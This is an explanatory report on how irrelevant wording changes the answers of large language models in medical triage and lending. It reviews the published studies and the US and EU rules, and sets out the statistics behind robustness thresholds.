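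*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers the newer models ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. On high-risk questions about breathing problems, they recommended too little urgency in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases respectively. Three models are too few to show that steadier models make fewer such errors, because two unrelated rankings of three items would be identical one time in six.

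### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten invented medical scenarios, then decided what kind of care to seek and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

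The chatbots didn't help. Participants who used them chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The researchers didn't vary the phrasing, because participants wrote their own messages, but their figures indicate how much of the failure phrasing could explain:

- Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.
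- In conversation with participants, they named one in about 69%.
- Participants included one in their final answer in fewer than 34.5%.

The participants' wording may have contributed to the first drop, of about 26 percentage points. Missing information is a more obvious cause, since 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The second drop, of at least 34 points, came after the model had already mentioned a correct possibility, so sensitivity to wording can't explain it.

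One pair of conversations does look like a flip. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between similar inputs, but without repeated runs of each message, we can't tell whether the difference came from the wording or from chance.

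The study also gives reason to doubt that testing a model alone will predict how it does with users. When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%. When participants used the models, neither the GPT-4o group nor the Llama 3 group differed significantly from the control group. Results from simulated patients predicted those of the human participants only weakly. If a 16-point gap in accuracy can largely disappear when people use the models, a gap of a few points in flip rate may disappear too.

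### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%), the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Those 64 answers came from just four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

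The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. They didn't test typing or paraphrases. Reassurance from relatives had the clearest effect, raising the share of answers in borderline cases that departed from the usual recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the answers stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. A relative's opinion, like a parent's worry, may carry some information, so it isn't plainly irrelevant. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data couldn't rule out a gap of up to 14 points in under-triage (advice that is less urgent than the case requires) between Black and white patients.

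The strongest evidence that an irrelevant feature affected the answers came from an invented case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also listed normal blood test results. Chance can't explain the difference, and a normal thyroid test doesn't make an overdose less likely. The blood tests add facts to the case, so this isn't strictly a perturbation. It is still a serious fault in a product on sale, although the researchers found it in a test and not by investigating harm to a real patient.

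Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object to the 51.6% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They point out that the prompt behind that figure forced the chatbot to pick a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four formats.

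| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged | All answers within the accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The format barely changed overall accuracy but had a large effect on the emergency cases. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. Many added that the patient should go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The judges had to reduce each answer to one letter, so they ignored this conditional advice.

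In another asthma case, written by the team, free-text answers removed the errors instead of adding them. GPT-5.2 chose the lettered option for emergency care in 4 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the 25 lettered answers and all 25 free-text answers, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A test that uses only one format may overstate or miss a danger, depending on the model and the case.

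This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the kind of model that underlies the product, not the product itself, and the models generated a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may sometimes have been worse. But a failure rate that ranges from 17% to 50% depending on the format can't be used to estimate how many real emergencies a chatbot misses.

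### Clinics in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 patient consultations at Penda Health's clinics from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for advice. The reviewers judged some of the advice harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%), and in 67 of those the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. They found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

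Nobody varied the phrasing, but a few errors depended on how the clinician had written the note. In 14 consultations the model misread a drug name or an abbreviation. For example, it read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Writing the phrase out would probably have prevented that error. But an abbreviation can be ambiguous, so this is more like a misunderstanding between colleagues than a reaction to stray white space. In another example, the advice reflected the wording of the clinic's standing instructions more than the patient's needs.

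A later randomised trial at the same clinics measured patients' health. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinicians treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with GPT-4o's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the difference could be due to chance. Independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

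This is reassuring about the tool as a whole, but the trial could easily have missed harm from irrelevant wording. Suppose wording changed the advice for 3% of the 4,693 patients in the assisted group, a third of those changes were harmful, clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice, and one in ten of the patients affected got worse within two weeks. That would add about three treatment failures to roughly 100, which is far too few for the trial to detect.

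### Incident and court records

Incident reports and court files can prove that a deployed model gave bad advice, but they are poor evidence of whether the wording of the question caused it, because they record only what one person asked and what the model replied. For example, the illegal advice from New York City's chatbot doesn't show whether a differently worded question would have got a lawful answer. To show that a typing error was to blame, an investigator would have to run the original and corrected messages many times on the same version of the model, with the same settings and instructions. The vendor may have withdrawn that version by the time a case reaches court.

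None of the user trials and field studies described here found that a typing error, the order of options or a name had harmed a real person. None provides comparable field evidence from law or finance, and the mortgage comparison with real lenders used old loan files, not decisions that a lender had made with the model. There is therefore no direct evidence here that sensitivity in tests predicts failures in use, but this does not show that the two are unrelated.

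### Why tests may exaggerate the danger

An operator usually writes the instructions once and keeps them. In the Kenyan trial, the software sent the same instructions every time, used a temperature of 0.1 and removed patients' names. Sensitivity to the operator's wording therefore can't cause two patients to be treated differently, and a name can't affect the advice if the model never receives it. But a badly worded instruction affects every patient, and the patient's or clinician's wording still varies.

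Further conversation can correct a bad first answer. In the test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-text replies included at least one question for the patient. In the British study, 7 of the 16 participants who started with an incomplete description added symptoms later. But extra detail didn't always help, and in two of the 30 conversations the model gave a correct answer first and then added incorrect ones.

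Professionals can also reject bad advice, although the Kenyan review suggests that they don't do it reliably. Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice and only about 22% of the helpful advice. The first figure may overstate how gullible they were, because much of the advice with major safety concerns endorsed or overlooked a mistake already in the clinician's notes. In those cases the model didn't cause the mistake, but it failed to catch it.

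Finally, some tests use perturbations that are rare in practice, such as the heavy typos in *Brittlebench*.

### Why tests may understate it

Most tests change one feature at a time, but a real message may combine lower case, typing errors, slang and missing punctuation. If five such features each had an independent 2% chance of changing the answer, about 10% of messages with all five would get a different answer. But the effects might cancel out or reinforce each other, and tests of single features can't show which.

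Real messages also contain less information. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues replaced the original prompt with a patient-style message and a free-text answer, accuracy fell by 2.0 points in cases that included measurements such as blood tests, and by 4.3 points in cases with symptoms only. Most people who write to a chatbot have only symptoms to report. They may also ask about more borderline cases than exam writers choose, and answers flip most easily in those cases.

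A test also treats each message as independent, but someone who always writes in lower case will do so whatever the illness. If that style leads to reduced-care errors, as it did with the older models in the 2025 study of patients' messages, the same people will face the extra risk each time.

### A study that would settle it

A decisive study would change only the text that the model reads, in a tool that people already use:

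1. Patients or clinicians write as they normally do.
2. Software makes a clean copy of each message, with the spelling corrected, abbreviations expanded and the layout standardised.
3. The software picks the original or the clean copy at random and sends it to the model. Neither the user nor the clinician knows which.
4. Researchers later run both copies many times on the same version of the model, to measure the net flip rate for each kind of message.
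5. Reviewers who don't know which copy the model received judge its advice and the final decision, and researchers record what happened to the patient.

Cleaning up messages avoids the ethical problem of adding errors to them. Choosing which messages to clean up at random matters because messy notes differ from neat ones in more than their writing. In the Kenyan review, 14% of the best-written notes contained a safety concern before the model gave any advice, compared with 63% of the worst. Anyone who simply compared neat and messy notes would blame the writing for problems that came from hurried or inexperienced care.

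Doctors would also have to check the clean copies. A physician who reviewed the 60 patient-style messages for Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 8 had changed the urgency or content of the case, so the team replaced them.

Whether the study is affordable depends on the outcome it measures. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.2% would take about 81,000 patients in each group, and more if each clinician treats many of them. About 3,100 per group would be enough to detect a rise in harmful advice from 7.8% to 9.8%. The main outcomes of a sensible trial would therefore be harmful advice and whether clinicians act on it, with patients' health as a secondary outcome.

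Researchers could test whether buyers should prefer models whose answers flip less often by randomly assigning cases to two versions of one model, one from before and one from after it was trained to flip less. The X-ray experiment shows that two such versions can have very different flip rates but similar accuracy. A lender could test the effect of names by hiding them in a random half of applications, but it would have to wait years to see who repaid.

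Some of this work could start with existing data. Bean and colleagues have published their participants' data, and Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the clinicians' notes, the model's advice and the patients' outcomes from their trial. Anyone could correct the spelling in these texts, rerun the model and count how often the advice gets better or worse. A rerun can't show how a patient would have replied to different advice, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance and score the model's recommendation only after it has asked its questions.

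## What do current rules require?

The US rules for banks, lenders and medical software and the EU's AI Act impose broad duties to manage risk, avoid discrimination, or build systems that cope with errors. None of them sets a numerical limit on how often a model may change its answer when irrelevant wording changes. Which duty applies depends on who is using the model and which feature of the prompt changed its answer.

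### Guidance for bank models

For 15 years, US bank supervisors worked from SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter on the statistical models that banks use to price loans and forecast losses. Under this guidance, banks were to check, where appropriate, how small changes in a model's inputs affected its output, because unexpectedly large effects could mean the model was unstable.

On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced that letter with SR 26-2, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The sections on testing and validation in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) no longer contain the advice about small changes. They describe a more general process:

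1. Developers state what the model is for and test whether it does that, for example on data from a later period.
2. Experts with enough independence to object examine the design and its limits, normally before anyone uses the model.
3. The bank compares the model's output with what actually happened. If the errors persistently exceed the bank's own performance thresholds, it considers adjusting or rebuilding the model.
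4. The bank keeps monitoring the model as its products, customers and markets change.

The thresholds in step 3 are the closest thing to a limit on errors, and each bank sets its own. The same process applies to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

This guidance doesn't cover language models. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a conventional statistical model to score loan applicants and a language model to read their letters therefore has guidance only for the statistical model. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for money-laundering checks, so a bank can't rely on it when using a language model to sort alerts.

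There is a case for the exclusion. Step 3 works well for a model that predicts defaults, since the bank eventually learns who defaulted, but badly for one that summarises a loan file, because no later event shows whether the summary was right. Steps 1 and 2 would still transfer easily to the summarising model, and either could naturally include a perturbation test.

The exclusion also removes less than it seems to, because the guidance is not enforceable and the agencies say that ignoring it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from badly managed models, and under the footnote, banks' own risk management should determine the controls for excluded tools. Banks do lose a common starting point. *Regulators' guidance on model risk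 leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future". It isn't clear whether they have issued it, but the OCC has since acted on its own.

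On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and the uses it lists include credit decisions.

The main principle in OCC (2026) is that controls should depend more on what happens if the system fails than on how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

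According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt their usual validation to a system whose answers vary from run to run. They may set monitoring thresholds based on the consequences of an error and how much variation they expect, and may monitor rare events that could do serious harm in addition to average performance. A bank that followed this advice would measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated, and would count missed money-laundering cases separately from the overall flip rate.

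But Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new supervisory expectations. It tells examiners what they may ask about. A bank that never tested how its model responds to rewording would not break any rule in the framework, though an examiner might question the omission.

Those conversations are already happening, mostly about other dangers. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. By October, regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese technology and could control autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). These questions are about cyberattacks and financial stability,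 so the answers would not reveal that an applicant had been refused a loan because of a typing error.

Two other developments could fill part of the gap. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The federal agencies are also revising their guidance on outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). That could matter a lot, since most banks get their language models from a vendor.

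### Lending after the change to Regulation B

Lending law is much stricter than the guidance on models, but only for some irrelevant features. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and a few other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, long recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

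The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the new official comment, quoted in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the Act does not prohibit practices that are neutral on their face unless they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis.

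The change affects irrelevant features very differently:

| What changed the decision | Old Regulation B | New Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's stated race | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| A name that suggests race | Treatment or impact | Uncertain without proof of intent |
| Typing errors, more common among people with limited English | Possible disparate impact | No claim without proof of intent |
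| Chance | No discrimination claim | No discrimination claim |

The clearest case is a prompt that states the applicant's race. If a model approves an application labelled white and rejects the same application labelled Black, as GPT-4 Turbo sometimes did in the 2024 mortgage test, the two applicants received different treatment because of race. The lender might reply that nobody at the bank intended it. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the new rule, interprets it as requiring proof of intentional discrimination. But the lender chose to put race in the prompt and then acted on the answer, so the defence looks weak. Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race for monitoring, and that field could easily end up in a file that a model reads.

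A rejected applicant would still have to show that race changed the decision in their case. The average gap from a paired audit can't prove that, so the applicant would need repeated runs of the same application on the lender's own system.

An applicant's name is neutral on its face, and most lenders include it in the prompt only because it is on the form. If a model infers race from the name and decides on that basis, the applicant could argue that this is racial discrimination. The lender would answer that the name was at most an unintended proxy, which the new comment allows. Neither argument is obviously wrong. But if the lender's own audit has revealed a gap and it carries on anyway, a court might take that as evidence of intent, which gives lenders a reason not to audit.

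The old rule's test for disparate impact had three parts, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose a lender's model reads a short letter from each applicant, and spelling mistakes lower the chance of approval by 4 percentage points. If 60% of applicants with limited English make such mistakes and 20% of other applicants do, the approval rate falls by 2.4 percentage points in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

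- *Does the practice burden a protected group more?* The gap is 1.6 points. Language isn't on the Act's list, so the applicants would have to show that the burden falls on people of particular national origins, and a court might consider the gap too small.
- *Does the practice meet a legitimate business need?* Using a model to read letters may do so. Reacting to spelling mistakes does not, unless the lender can show that bad spellers repay less often.
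- *Could the lender meet the need in a less harmful way?* Almost certainly, since it could correct the spelling before the model reads the letter.

So the applicants would have struggled with the first question but had a strong case on the other two. Under the new Regulation B, they no longer have a claim unless the lender meant to disadvantage them, even though the fault serves no business purpose and costs almost nothing to fix.

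If a model's answers vary at random and no group loses more often, neither theory of discrimination applies. A lender whose model randomly reverses a tenth of its decisions on a second run may be treating applicants arbitrarily, but that alone isn't discrimination.

### Other routes for an impact claim

Lenders can't safely stop testing for disparate impact, because several other laws still prohibit practices that cause it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. NCLC argues that these claims remain valid even though the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. A mortgage applicant harmed by the spelling problem may therefore have a federal claim that a credit card applicant does not.

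For cards, car loans and personal loans, the rules depend largely on the state. New York, Illinois, California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have laws that can support disparate-impact claims. New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders on the day the CFPB published its rule, reminding them that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. A national lender would have to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere or use different systems in different states.

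The rule may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down. The Alliance argues, among other things, that the rule contradicts the Act and that the CFPB failed to answer substantive objections. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Individual borrowers can also sue under the Act and argue that it covers disparate impact, regardless of the CFPB's interpretation. Greenberg Traurig notes that courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute since a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

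They may not succeed. In *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, a former CFPB official told American Banker that the bureau has a strong argument because the current Supreme Court looks closely at a law's wording. According to the same article, there is still a practical reason for caution, because the limitation period is five years and a future administration could review loans that models decide today.

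One unchanged part of Regulation B may cover faults that discrimination law misses. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons or explain how to get them. If a model rejected an application because of the applicant's debts, but would have approved it with the spelling corrected, a letter that cites only the debts is incomplete at best. Models' written explanations often leave out such influences, so a lender that copies those explanations into its letters may unknowingly give false reasons.

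### Medical software in the United States

In medicine, a model's legal status depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals, as long as it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

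That second condition assumes that a doctor who can check the reasoning can catch the error. This is plausible for a wrong dose, but checking the reasoning is a poor safeguard against sensitivity to irrelevant features, because the doctor sees the answer to only one version of the message. The FDA's January 2026 revision of its decision support guidance also relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. With a single recommendation, the doctor loses the list of options that would give at least some sign that the choice was close.

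The exclusion for professionals does not cover advice to patients, but a general chatbot may still avoid device regulation if its maker makes no medical claims for it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People nevertheless ask such products for diagnoses, so actual use can differ greatly from the stated purpose. The messages most likely to contain typos, slang and missing punctuation may therefore go to the products with the least official testing.

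When software does count as a device, the maker must provide evidence about its safety and performance. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for relevant subgroups. A reviewer could reasonably ask for tests on messages written by people with limited English as part of this. But the draft sets no limit on how often irrelevant changes to a prompt may change the software's answer. A maker could also satisfy the request for subgroup results with accuracy figures, which can hide such changes because shifts from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other.

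### The EU's duty of robustness

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty that covers sensitivity to irrelevant wording. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in particular those that arise from their interaction with people. This clearly covers a patient's typing mistake. It applies less clearly to paraphrases and the order of answer options, which aren't errors, but a model whose answers change with them could still fail the requirement of consistent performance.

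The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and helping a court to interpret the law or apply it to the facts. The list does not include a law firm's contract tool, and it does not cover every health question that someone might type into a general chatbot.

The Act does not set a required level of robustness. Another article requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. This is stricter than anything in the US bank guidance, because providers must choose a measure and a limit before testing and can't pick flattering ones afterwards. But because the choice is theirs, one provider could adopt a maximum net flip rate of 1% while another reports accuracy on clean text, and each could argue that its choice was appropriate.

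Technical standards should narrow that freedom. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act, so a standard that required perturbation tests would soon make them normal practice. But the European standards bodies fell behind schedule, which was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the duties. For uses on the high-risk list, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, which included many medical devices under the original Act, they apply from 2 August 2028.

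Until then, Article 15 indicates what regulators will eventually ask for, but a refused borrower cannot enforce it. EU equality law already applies. Unlike the new Regulation B, it forbids indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, which is close to the American idea of disparate impact. A European borrower who was refused a loan because the model reacted to a non-native speaker's spelling could therefore bring a claim without proving that the lender intended to discriminate, but would have to show that the burden fell more heavily on a particular ethnic group.

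## What threshold could a regulator or deployer set?

No legal limit exists, so a regulator, or a hospital or bank that uses a model, has to decide how much sensitivity is too much. It could limit any of four quantities. The example limits in the table are invented.

| What is limited | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net flip rate | At most 2 points | Instability, even where nobody knows the right answer | Whether the flips do harm |
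| Harmful flips | At most 1 reduced-care error per 1,000 messages | Changes that send sick people home | Unneeded visits, and errors made under every wording |
| Gap between model and staff | Harmful advice at most 2 points more common | A switch that makes care worse overall | Errors that fall on a few people |
| Gap between groups | Approval rates at most 1 point apart | A consistent disadvantage | Errors that hit everyone equally |

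The cap on the net flip rate is the cheapest to check because it needs no answer key, but that rate includes harmless flips as well as dangerous ones. A cap on harmful flips excludes the harmless ones but requires paying professionals to label the cases.

### Passing the test with a useless model

A model that tells every patient to see a doctor can meet all four limits. Its answer never flips, it never sends a sick patient home, and it treats every group alike. It also outperforms the staff if the comparison counts only missed care. One remedy, recommended by the 2025 survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, is to report a target level of risk together with coverage, the share of cases the model handles itself. A hospital could require that the model make at most 1 harmful flip per 1,000 messages and settle at least half of the messages that don't need a doctor.

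A vendor can also lower the flip rate by making the model less responsive to the case. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in several equivalent wordings. In one comparison, the 27B MedGemma had a flip rate of 9.4%, about half that of the 4B version. But when they replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, the 27B model kept the same answer 85% of the time and the 4B model 66%. Some of this may be harmless, since "no" is often right if most X-rays lack the finding in question. Still, swapping in another patient's X-ray changed only 20% of the 27B model's answers.

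One retrained version of the 4B model had a flip rate of 3.3% on X-rays from a Boston hospital, compared with 6.7% for the original. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% for the original. A regulator who set a 5% cap and tested only on the Boston X-rays would have approved the retrained version and rejected the original, even though the original was more accurate on the Spanish X-rays. A third version, with changes to only a few layers, did well on both measures, so a low flip rate doesn't have to mean lower accuracy.

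### No worse than the staff

Drug trials often use a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The same approach works for a model. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes comparison with clinicians as one of the main evaluation designs and lists disagreement between clinicians as an important part of it.

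Suppose staff give harmful advice on 8% of messages and a hospital will accept up to 10% from the model. To test the model, the hospital would need about 2,300 messages answered by staff and 2,300 answered by the model. A model as good as the staff would then have an 80% chance of passing, and one that is 2 points worse would have a 5% chance.

If the vendor has to show that the gap is below 2 points, a small test works against it because the margin of error will be too wide. But if the rule only requires "no statistically significant difference", a small test helps the vendor, since it is more likely to miss a real gap. In JudgeSense, 36 of the 87 results that met the standard for self-agreement showed effects too small for the test to detect reliably. Bellibatlu and colleagues call these results uninformative and don't treat them as evidence of no effect, and a regulator should do the same.

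A vendor can also choose a weak comparator, such as inexperienced staff working at speed. The comparison should count all harmful advice, not just flips, because nobody has a reliable figure for how often doctors' own answers change with wording. Even a model that passes a fair comparison can harm different people than the staff would. If the staff's errors are scattered and the model's fall mostly on people who write in lower case, the totals may match while that group does much worse with the model.

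### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit on gaps between groups is in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

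The four-fifths rule would have missed the racial gap in the 2024 mortgage audit. GPT-4 Turbo approved roughly 95% of the applications labelled white and 87% of those labelled Black, a ratio of about 0.91, yet it rejected the applications labelled Black more than two and a half times as often. When most applicants are approved, the ratio of approval rates can stay close to 1 even if rejection rates differ greatly. When few are approved, a small gap can fail the rule, as with selection rates of 3% and 2%, which are only one percentage point apart.

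The four-fifths rule is also less reliable with small samples. If every applicant in two groups of 20 has a 50% chance of selection, luck alone will put the ratio of the groups' selection rates below four-fifths more than 40% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule can produce large errors in both directions. The guidelines allow for this, since a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

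The rule also doesn't suit a paired audit in which only the stated race changes. It is meant to screen neutral practices, where some difference between groups may have an innocent cause. When two applications differ only in the race label, there is no such cause, so there is no reason to tolerate a gap of up to a fifth. A lender could also close a gap by rejecting more white applicants, which would help nobody.

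The rule may soon disappear from federal employment policy. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind them. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

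Rescinding the guidelines would not end disparate-impact claims. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and that some states have enacted or proposed bias-testing rules for AI hiring tools. But a bank or hospital that adopted the four-fifths ratio now would be using a crude measure that its sponsor wants to drop.

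### How many clean cases are enough?

A limit is only useful if someone can show that a model meets it. Suppose a tester tries n unrelated cases and finds no flips. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean cases, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. Even one or two flips raise the number considerably:

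| Flips found | Cases needed for "below 1%" | Cases needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Drug-safety specialists use the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If a fifth of 3,000 test messages come from patients who write informally, a clean result on those 600 messages supports only the claim that the rate for these patients is below 0.5%.

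The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every harmful flip. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was before treating a count of zero as reassuring. If the tester spots only half of the harmful flips, finding none in 3,000 cases supports only the claim that the rate is below 0.2%.

Testing a model against a cap on the net flip rate usually takes more cases, because most models sometimes change their answers when a prompt is repeated. For a model with a repeat baseline of 4% that doesn't react to wording at all, a tester would need about 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the net flip rate is below 2 percentage points, and about 19,000 to have the same chance of showing that it is below half a point.

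### Reworded copies of one case

A vendor short of cases might write 100, reword each one 30 times and report 3,000 tests, but this is weaker evidence than 3,000 separate cases. Suppose the model fails on 1% of cases, such as those involving one rare drug, however they are worded. A random set of 100 cases has a 37% chance of including none of these, and the vendor's 3,000 tests would then show no failures.

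Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective number of cases:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

N is the total number of tests, m is the number of wordings per case, and r measures how similar the results are for copies of the same case, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as about 194 independent cases, and a result with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5%. Additional wordings are still worth testing because they can reveal a phrasing that makes a particular case fail, but they don't replace testing more patients.

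The same problem affects grading. Using a panel of models instead of doctors to decide which flips are harmful might save money, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In work by Kohli that Bellibatlu and colleagues cite, nine leading LLM judges provided only about as much independent information as two. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends checking such judges against human labels.

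### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah already lets an AI system earn more independence in stages. The company Doctronic uses the system to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, describes three phases:

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
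2. The system issues the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
3. Doctors check a random sample.

The system has to show "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, but the letter doesn't set a number. The size of each phase limits what the state can learn. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients and a second of 1,000, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. If none of 250 renewals were harmful, the state could conclude that the rate of harmful renewals is below 1.2%. Reviewing 250 per class would be a much stronger test, because it would support that conclusion for each class separately.

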